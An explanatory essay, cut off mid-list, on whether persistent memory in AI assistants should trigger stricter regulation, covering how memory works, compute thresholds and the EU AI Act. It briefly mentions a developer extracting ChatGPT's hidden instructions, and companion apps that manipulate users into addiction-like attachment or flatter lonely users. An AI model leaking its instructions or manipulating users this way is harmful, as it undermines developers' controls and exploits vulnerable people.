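# Should persistent memory and cross-session state trigger stricter AI regulation?

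## How AI systems carry information from one session to the next

Persistent memory is information that an AI system keeps after a session ends and can use in a later one. A session is one continuous conversation or task. Most big consumer assistants now have persistent memory. Regulators more often look at the computing power used to train a model, its measured capability, and the use its maker intends for it. The policy question is whether persistent memory should trigger stricter rules, in place of those factors or alongside them.

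In nearly every current product, the model itself does not change as someone uses it, although the word "memory" suggests that it does. This affects where a rule could be effective.

### Fixed weights and added text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in service. Someone can chat with it every day for a month and the weights will be the same at the end, unless the developer has switched to a new version. On its own, the model is therefore stateless, meaning that it starts each session with no information from earlier ones.

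The surrounding software supplies the memory. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, describe how developers do it. They save chat logs, or summaries of chats, or details such as names and preferences, and supply these to the model in later conversations. The simplest way to write this down is

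p = [M || q]

where q is the user's new query, M is the user's memory set written out as text, the double bar means joining end to end, and p is the prompt the model receives. Everyone shares the same weights. So if two people type the same q and get systematically different answers, the difference comes from M. Set M to nothing and the system is stateless again.

Real prompts also include the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. When the store grows too big to paste in whole, the software pastes only the part that looks relevant to the query, so M in the formula becomes a selection from M. OpenAI similarly tells ChatGPT users in *How does Reference saved memories work* that relevant information from past conversations may go into new ones, and that ChatGPT doesn't keep every detail.

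The first version of ChatGPT's memory was simple, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*. In February 2024 he got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions and found a new tool called "bio". The model could send the tool a note, which would then appear in the instructions for later conversations. Willison also noticed that Anthropic's feature for importing memories from a rival assistant is just a prompt that asks the rival to list everything it has stored, so that the user can copy the list across. Memory that can be copied and pasted from one company's assistant to another's isn't part of either model.

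The same model can therefore be stateful in one product and stateless in another, or even both within the same product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's own computer, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A rule that classified models by whether they have memory would have trouble classifying the model behind Cowork.

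### The forms memory takes

"Memory" covers several quite different arrangements, and they differ most in how much the user can see of them.

| Form | Who writes it | Where it sits | Can the user read or delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | User and model, as they talk | In the prompt, during the session | Can read the visible conversation; a log may outlast the session |
| Saved facts | The user on request, or the model unprompted | A list on the provider's servers | Usually both, item by item |
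| Summaries and searches of past chats | Background software, or a search at the time of the query | Provider's servers, beside the chat logs | Often in part; removal may mean deleting the original chats too |
| Inferred profile | Software that analyses the user's behaviour | Provider's servers, sometimes as numbers only | Varies; sometimes neither |
| An agent's own files | The agent | Storage that the developer or provider controls | Only if the developer offers a way |
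| Store shared by several agents | Each agent that uses it | One common store | Depends on the product; in Claude, both |
| Retraining on use | The developer | The model's weights | Neither; the user can only opt out beforehand |

The context window is the text a model can use when it produces a response. Within a session, the software resends earlier messages, in full or in summary, along with each new one, so a chatbot can refer to something said ten minutes ago. Sampson and Bogen compare this to sticky notes. Strictly speaking, it isn't persistent memory, because the model loses access to the text when the user starts a new session.

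How much that distinction matters depends on how long a session can last, and sessions have been getting longer. Anthropic's *Release notes* record a change in November 2025 that lets most Claude conversations continue indefinitely. When a chat nears its limit, the software summarises the earlier messages and carries on. In February 2026 Anthropic released a model with a context window of a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word), and in March it introduced a Cowork thread that stays open across phone and desktop. A user who never closes the chat gets much of what memory offers, even though formally nothing passes from one session to the next.

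Most people picture AI memory as saved facts, a list of short notes such as "prefers bullet points". These notes are easy to inspect but miss a lot. OpenAI admits in *Dreaming* (2026) that its first system depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember, and that the notes went stale. Custom instructions are similar, but the user writes them directly.

Developers have used the whole chat history in two ways to catch what saved facts miss. OpenAI runs a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many conversations and writes a running summary. Claude's chat search looks through old conversations when the user asks about them, and shows the search on screen with links to the chats it found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually matches by meaning, so a query can find a chat that shares none of its words. Willison, writing in 2025, much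 preferred the visible search. ChatGPT at that time put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one, and he could not tell which details it had included.

That complaint is still partly valid. OpenAI offers a readable summary of what ChatGPT remembers and a "Sources" list under some answers, but its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, cautions that the summary may leave things out and that the list may not show everything that shaped a response. Anthropic makes a stronger promise for Claude's newer memory, saying that everything in it appears in a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete.

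Inferred profiles go beyond what the user said. An assistant might pitch its explanations to a user's apparent profession, or work out from repeated corrections how that person likes problems solved. Sampson and Bogen point out that developers often compress such profiles into long strings of numbers, which makes it hard to tell what a profile has captured, let alone show it to the user. Google's business product, Gemini Enterprise, is a mild case. It infers a user's location and style preferences, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing and whom Willison quotes, describes a less mild case. The Bing team had meant to let people see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after finding that people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". This is a small anecdote, but it suggests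 that a company can have commercial reasons to hide the most revealing form of memory from users.

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, also write notes for themselves. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets developers set this up. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket, and Claude first checks a folder of files it wrote earlier. The developer's application stores the files and carries out every read and write, so Anthropic doesn't control the stored files. The person whose ticket it is may not know the folder exists. Consumer products do this too. Google discloses in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that when Gemini works on a task, it saves text files and code on a remote computer, and that these can include sensitive material from the user's other apps. Gemini users can clear these files in the settings.

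Several agents can also read from and write to the same memory store. Since August 2026, Claude's ordinary chat and its cloud-based Cowork tasks have shared a single memory, and Claude Duet, a newer agent that acts on its own initiative, also uses it. A user's passing remark in a chat can therefore affect what a different agent with more tools does later.

Retraining changes the otherwise fixed weights described above. Unless the user has switched the relevant setting off, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, and Google trains on saved Gemini activity. This creates a different kind of memory, which isn't attached to the user who supplied the information and affects the answers everyone gets. Nobody can delete one person's contribution from the weights the way they would delete a saved fact. Developers could in principle train a separate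 model on each user's history, but Sampson and Bogen say developers mostly customise models for groups of users or fields of work.

### One peanut allergy, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant for packed lunch ideas in January and mentions being allergic to peanuts. That information stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so the lunches should be safe. If the same user starts a new session in June and asks for a noodle dish for six, the assistant can account for the allergy only if the system saved it or the user mentions it again.

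First, the system has to extract the fact from the conversation, and this is the step where it is most likely to leave the fact out deliberately. An allergy is health information, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can handle differently on their default settings. Metz (2024) opened *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now*, a report on the original launch, with a user's avocado allergy as an example of what ChatGPT might now retain indefinitely. But OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks it to, according to *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Claude also leaves health out of memory by default, though users can switch on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy to illustrate the benefit of doing so. The setting doesn't apply to earlier conversations, so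 a user who mentions a peanut allergy in January and switches the setting on in March still has no peanut allergy in memory. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever Memory is on.

Extraction can also go wrong by accident. If the lunches were for the user's son, the note may list the son's allergy as the user's.

The system then stores a summary, which has to be short, so "allergic to peanuts" can turn into "prefers nut-free recipes", which reads like a matter of taste. A saved fact also stays the same even if the boy outgrows his allergy. OpenAI built dreaming partly to fix this, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once the trip is over. But a process that rewrites memories automatically could also drop or soften one that should have stayed, and OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT always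 to remember.

In June the software has to retrieve the note. The query mentions noodles and six guests but not allergies, so the system must identify a remark about packed lunches as relevant from that alone. ChatGPT searches the history only when doing so seems likely to help. The note may also be unavailable, because ChatGPT lets users restrict a project to its own conversations. If the user asks the June question inside such a project, ChatGPT can't retrieve the allergy note from outside it.

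Finally, the model has to use the information it receives. Even with the peanut allergy in the prompt, it can still suggest a satay sauce. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's own test scores for the old system in 2025 and the new one in 2026. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances change from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains are large, but the scores are still far below what people would accept from a hospital chart. OpenAI illustrates the preference test with a vegetarian asking for meal ideas, which is close to the peanut case, and the new system still fails that test more than a quarter of the time. The tests use prompts where memory matters, so they don't measure the error rate in everyday use. The model may well follow a clearly stated allergy more reliably than a vague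 preference.

When an assistant stores information about a user with a peanut allergy, the dangerous mistake is to leave out the allergy without telling the user. People using a stateless assistant know to mention the allergy every time, but they may stop if they believe the assistant remembers it. Leaving health information out of memory by default protects privacy but makes this omission more likely. A rule that only pushed companies to store less would therefore reduce the privacy risk but could increase the risk that the assistant doesn't account for an allergy.

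Suppose the user now wants to delete the record of the allergy. In ChatGPT, that can mean deleting both the saved memory and the chat it came from, then checking the summary, any files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries it produced, so the user has to remove those separately. In Gemini, deleting the chat stops it from shaping later answers, but if a human reviewer has already looked at it, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, disconnected from the account.

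Switching memory off doesn't always make a system entirely stateless. OpenAI may still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. Google keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, though it doesn't use them for personalisation. Anyone writing a legal definition of a "stateful" system has to decide whether such limited use and retention count.

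### How the feature spread

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, as it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). That spring it extended memory to all subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan outside Europe and South Korea, according to VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history*. Free users had it by September.

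The bigger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT started to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations as well as the saved list. A lighter version reached free users that June. In June 2026 OpenAI launched the current system, built on dreaming, for paying users in the United States, and planned to extend it to free users and other countries over the next few weeks. Throughout, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as something users can turn off or opt out of, which implies that it is on by default.

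Meta gave Meta AI a memory for details from one-to-one chats in January 2025, starting in the United States and Canada. Google had an early version for Gemini subscribers, but they had to ask Gemini to look at past chats. On 13 August 2025 (the date given in 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’*, 2025), Google made Gemini learn from past conversations automatically. Google stated in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that the setting is on by default. At first it worked with only one model and in selected countries. Google later extended it to all users in Canada, as announced in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, and to Britain, as announced in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. It is on by default in both countries. Yet Google also lists Memory among the features for which it relies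 on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection law, which is somewhat at odds with turning it on by default.

Anthropic introduced memory more slowly but then caught up. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* reports that Claude gained the ability to search past chats in August 2025, followed by memory for business customers in September and for individual subscribers from October. Free users got memory on 2 March 2026. In July, Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation, and in August it added the shared store and the setting for sensitive topics. Memory is now on by default for every individual plan.

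Memory is also starting to be on by default in business accounts, where providers used to be more cautious. It starts on in most organisations created on Claude's business plans since 31 October 2026, while in most that joined earlier it stays off until each member turns it on. The main exceptions are in sensitive settings. OpenAI leaves its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Anthropic does not start members with memory on in organisations set up for US health-privacy law or on its government platforms. OpenAI also keeps Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer back to what a user did in other apps and websites on a Mac, off until the user asks for it, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* for August 2026.

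## How laws choose which AI systems get stricter rules

Legislators rarely put the same duties on every AI system. Instead, they apply stricter duties when a trigger is met, which is a specified fact about a system or its maker. Road law, for example, requires a special licence to drive a vehicle above a certain weight, however careful the driver is. This rule works well enough because weight is easy to check and heavy vehicles do more damage in a crash.

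A memory trigger would apply stricter rules to AI systems with cross-session state, meaning anything that carries over between sessions and affects their behaviour. Legislators already use several other triggers. They have argued most about computing power, and that debate is a good guide to designing a memory trigger well.

### The kinds of trigger

The usual trigger for the largest models is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Legislators set a compute threshold, and any model above it gets the stricter rules.

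A law can instead set stricter rules based on what a model can do. The EU AI Act has a strict class for general-purpose models (those that can handle many different tasks) with "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage attached to the law to explain its reasons, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. Some AI developers also set capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

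A third approach is to select systems by their intended use. Colorado's legislature did this in 2024 with a statute on "high-risk" systems. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes these as systems that make, or weigh heavily in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The EU AI Act also has classes based on use.

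Some laws apply to AI products with certain features, and memory is already one of those features. New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the law's definition of a companion includes keeping information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, as well as conditions on emotional and personal conversation.

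Legislators may also consider the developer's size, usually to spare small companies. California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

### The compute thresholds as they stand

The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The figure is still in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of the approach, one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 1,000 of these chips running continuously for a year to reach the EU threshold, and roughly 10,000 to reach the American one, which is ten times higher.

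Once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*,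 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments.

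New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles the Californian law, though many descriptions of it are out of date. The version lawmakers first passed in 2025, posted on the New York State Senate's site, required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in compute or to be a distilled copy of one that did. The 2026 replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both criteria. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, and makes large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

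| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Effect | Presumption of systemic risk | Model counts as a frontier model | Model counts as a frontier model |
| Can the developer contest it? | Yes | No provision for it | No provision for it |
| Can a model below the line come in? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Not without a change to the definition | Not without a change to the definition |
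| Extra duties by revenue | No | Yes, above $500 million | Yes, above $500 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is a practical criterion largely because developers know the figure early. Training a large model takes months of planning and a lot of reserved hardware, so a provider can tell before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. EU legislators gave this reason in a recital that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The other criteria can only be measured later, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release.

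Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies that rent out the hardware can verify this without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold mostly spares small firms without anyone having to define "small".

Training compute is indirectly linked to danger. As developers put more compute into training, a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and more able models can do more damage in the wrong hands and have more people relying on them. These relationships are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives convenience as the main reason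 laws use compute, because a threshold easily, if imperfectly, identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance.

Counting training compute is not straightforward, because developers usually refine a model after the main training run. All three laws include compute from at least some of that later work, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They estimate that it is around 1% of the total in most cases, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, which was in 2024. They also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A change that adds little to the compute count can therefore have a large effect on the model. Persistent memory is the extreme case, since adding a store of user information to a finished model takes no training compute.

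### Where compute falls short

Training keeps getting more efficient. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list several new designs that need fewer calculations, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. As these methods spread, capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. But developers have also been using more compute. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it would take less than two years to cover the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

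Efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), who covers EU regulation for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass the EU threshold within months and the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Commission can change this number without new legislation. If the number is still this hard to keep current, a legal definition of memory is unlikely to be easier.

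Distillation is a more direct way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislators anticipated this but later dropped the clause that dealt with it. EU legislators count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which should cover part of the process, but it is less clear whether they also count the compute used to train the large model.

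Developers can also shift computing from training to use. A model that spends longer computing each answer can perform as well as one trained with more compute, but a training threshold doesn't count the compute spent on answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes this shift as one way to get around the law. Memory products also do some of their computing after release. For instance, the compute used by OpenAI's dreaming process doesn't count toward the training total of the model that later reads its summaries.

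For memory, though, the biggest gap is that a compute threshold applies to the model and its developer, and barely accounts for the product people use. Companies that only deploy other firms' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If a small company licenses a frontier model and builds a companion app that remembers every conversation for years, the model's developer has duties under the Act, but the company that decided to keep the conversations has none. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. It is fairly clearly not sufficient for the companion app, because training compute does not measure what the app remembers.

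The two state laws were written to address catastrophic risk, which both define as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An assistant that slowly learns to flatter one lonely user won't meet that definition, even if ten million other people separately have the same experience. Memory might contribute to a catastrophe in other ways, for instance by helping an agent pursue a plan over many sessions. But many worries about memory concern privacy and influence, where harm builds up one person at a time, and a compute threshold is the wrong tool for those.

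Defenders of compute thresholds have a good answer to most of the other objections. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as an initial filter, so that regulators know which models to examine and companies have to study the risks of their largest models. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and most AI rules would not depend on compute at all. On this view, it matters little that some models above the threshold are harmless, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and testing. Anthropic took a similar position when it endorsed SB 53. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote it as calling 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" while warning that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

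The filter argument is a weaker defense when the filter misses systems that need stricter rules, because a later stage has to catch them. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating a smaller model for stricter rules, but California and New York have no second stage. Their legislators accepted this gap for now. California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

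Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold and so release worse models. This seems unlikely at the frontier, where stopping early would mean losing to competitors. Heim and Koessler add that training less usually produces a less capable, and therefore less dangerous, model.

### Five tests for a trigger

The argument over compute suggests five questions to ask about any trigger.

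1. Does it track harm? As the triggering fact becomes more pronounced, harm should become more likely or more severe.
2. Can people measure it in advance? A developer should know whether the rules apply before it has built and sold the product.
3. Does it separate risky systems from the rest? Engines contribute to nearly every serious car crash, but "has an engine" would be a useless way to pick out dangerous cars.
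4. Is it hard to evade? The cheapest way to escape the rule should be to make the product safer.
5. Is it cheap to apply? Companies and regulators should be able to settle most cases without a long investigation.

California's legislators wrote parts of this list into SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

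None of the existing triggers passes all five tests:

| Trigger | Tracks harm? | Known in advance? | Separates risky systems? | Hard to evade? | Cheap to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, for catastrophic risks | Yes, before training ends | Less well as more models pass the line | Mostly, apart from distillation and computing at the time of use | Yes |
| Measured capability | Better than compute | Only once the model exists | Well, if the tests are good | Weak testing can hide a capability | No |
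| Intended use | Yes, for harms tied to that use | Yes, before launch | Poorly for general assistants | The developer describes the use | Fairly |
| Product feature | Depends on the feature | Yes, until an update adds it | Poorly if most products have it | A redesign may be enough | Yes, if the definition is clear |
| Developer's revenue | Hardly | Yes | Only by size | Yes, since affiliates count | Yes |

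A memory trigger has the strengths and weaknesses listed in the product-feature row. The basic check would be easy, because a company knows whether its software saves things. But regulators would have to keep checking, because a company can add memory to an existing product with an update, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, whereas training compute is fixed once training ends. Separation looks like a serious problem, because most big consumer assistants now have memory. Evasion could also be a serious problem if a company can replace memory with a single endless conversation. Deciding whether memory tracks harm requires evidence that the other four tests can't provide.

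### Three roles for memory in a law

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the role memory plays in the law. Memory could be the sole trigger, so that any system that kept cross-session state would go into the stricter class, regardless of its maker or purpose. This is the most demanding role because a mistake has serious consequences. For example, a recipe app that remembers a nut allergy would get the same duties as a companion app that keeps years of confessions. A sole trigger therefore has to do well on all five tests, especially separation.

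A law could instead treat memory as one factor among several. New York's companion law includes memory in a definition with several conditions, all of which a product has to meet. This excludes the recipe app, but a company could also avoid the law by dropping whichever condition it needs least. Alternatively, a law could let a regulator weigh a list of factors, as the Commission does when it designates a model below the compute threshold. A company couldn't escape the stricter rules just by removing one factor, but it also couldn't be sure beforehand what the regulator would decide. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that this kind of uncertainty would chill innovation.

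Finally, memory could be the subject of a feature rule, which governs how a function may be used regardless of the system's class. A law might require every assistant with memory to let users see and delete what it has saved, or forbid the use of saved health details in advertising. Such a rule still needs a definition of memory, but mistakes in the definition do much less harm. If the rule accidentally covers the recipe app because it saves a user's nut allergy, the developer has to add a delete button but doesn't have to carry out a systemic risk assessment. The drawback is that a feature rule covers only conduct its drafters anticipated, while a trigger can impose a general duty to look for risks that nobody has listed yet.

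## What the EU AI Act says about systems that remember

The EU AI Act does not impose stricter rules on an AI system just because it has persistent memory. The Act classifies most systems by their intended use, so the provider of an assistant that stores someone's intimate disclosures for years can have very few duties under it. Memory can change a system's classification, mainly when the system evaluates people in a field such as hiring or education.

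Article 3(1) of the Act, which defines an AI system, comes closest to mentioning memory. It says that such a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and that it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission added that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. That fairly describes an assistant with memory, though a company might reply that saving a note isn't self-learning because the model's weights stay the same.

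This dispute hardly affects classification. Because of the word "may", a system doesn't have to change to count as an AI system, and changing, even daily, brings no extra duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, and Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, give the new dates.

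| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August |
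| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review notes that the delay for listed uses covers employment and education. The part of the Act that matters most for memory therefore doesn't apply yet.

The Omnibus also changed some duties, but none of the changes depends on whether a system remembers anything. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The new bans cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

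### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

The Act has four risk classes, which the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) calls unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or no risk. Article 5 contains the bans, two of which could apply to an assistant that uses what it remembers against its user.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can breach either rule without intending the harm, and it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7%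 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In separate guidelines on the bans, also from February 2025, the Commission treats personalisation as a possible means of manipulation. One of its examples is a system that causes significant harm by using someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. Another is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people attached to it, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But the Commission regards personalisation as lawful persuasion when a system bases its recommendations on transparent methods and on preferences the user controls. A company should therefore find it easier to defend an assistant whose memory users can read and edit than one that keeps hidden profiles.

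The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position. Exploiting an adult's loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), but a regulator would have to prove that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique. Article 5(1)(b) does recognise age as a vulnerability, so it could still protect a lonely 13-year-old.

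In one respect, the bans suit memory better than the American catastrophic-risk laws do. Recital 29 says the harm from exploiting a vulnerability can accumulate over time, so a regulator doesn't need to find one terrible conversation. Proof would still be hard, because someone would have to show that hundreds of mostly harmless chats together distorted a person's behaviour and that this distortion caused the harm. The best evidence available might be the chat logs and saved memories, which the company holds.

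According to the guidelines, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers also must not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited manner. Regulators could only start enforcing the bans in August 2026, so it is unknown how much weight they will give to memory.

### High-risk uses and the profiling clause

An AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a safety check or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The product route matters for some chatbots. If a company markets a chatbot as a treatment for a specific mental health condition, the chatbot probably counts as a medical device, according to the European Commission's report. A chatbot that offers only "wellbeing" support usually doesn't.

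Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under each heading it lists particular uses, such as deciding who gets into a university. Article 6(3) exempts systems that play only a minor part in a listed use, and this is where memory can matter. The classification works as follows:

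1. The provider checks whether the system's intended use is on the list. If it isn't, the system is not high-risk by this route, however much it remembers.
2. If the use is on the list, the system is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption.
3. To qualify, the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.
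4. The system loses the exemption if it profiles people, even if its job is a limited one.

In symbols,

H = L and (P or not E)

where H means that the system is high-risk through Annex III, L that its use is on the list, P that it profiles people, and E that it meets the conditions in step 3. If L is false, H is false whatever the other values are. Memory can make a difference only if L is true, and it does so mostly through P. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Roughly, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.

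Suppose a university uses software to sort incoming applications by course. The EU AI Act lists admissions as a high-risk use, but sorting is a narrow procedural task, so the software is exempt. The developer then releases an update that lets the software keep notes on applicants from year to year, and it starts showing admissions staff entries such as "applied twice before, weak essays both times". Because the software now uses its memory to evaluate people, it loses the exemption and becomes high-risk.

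But the software could lose the exemption even without memory. If it scored each essay once and saved nothing about the applicant, it would still be profiling. If it stored only which courses were full, it would keep the exemption. The profiling clause depends on what the system does with information about people, which seems a better guide to the risk of an unfair decision than whether the system saves that information.

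The clause also doesn't specify whose profile counts. An assistant that only sorts applications might learn that one member of staff is careless on Fridays and start double-checking that person's work. Under a literal reading of the clause, the assistant has profiled someone and lost the exemption, even though it has evaluated no applicant. Legislators probably didn't intend this. The Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and they would be a sensible place to clarify the point.

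Annex III also lists emotion recognition, which can make companion apps high-risk. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so an app that detects sadness in someone's voice and saves "sad tonight" may well be high-risk. An app that infers the same sadness from typed messages isn't high-risk under this entry, even though the note it saves could have exactly the same effect on the next conversation.

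### Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for three years may therefore have seen the notice only once, at the start. Article 50 doesn't require providers to mention that the system remembers or to show what it has saved. Data protection law has its own rules on disclosing this.

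In its report, the European Commission suggests that these disclosures could reduce some of the risks of self-help chatbots, including psychological ones. This seems optimistic, because people can know that a chatbot is software and still become attached to it. The disclosures also don't warn them about the chatbot's memory, which may make it seem to know them.

General-purpose models have separate rules. For models below the 10^25 compute threshold, the Commission decides whether to designate them as posing systemic risk by using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are:

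- the model's number of parameters, or weights;
- the quality or size of its training data;
- its training compute;
- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- its measured capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
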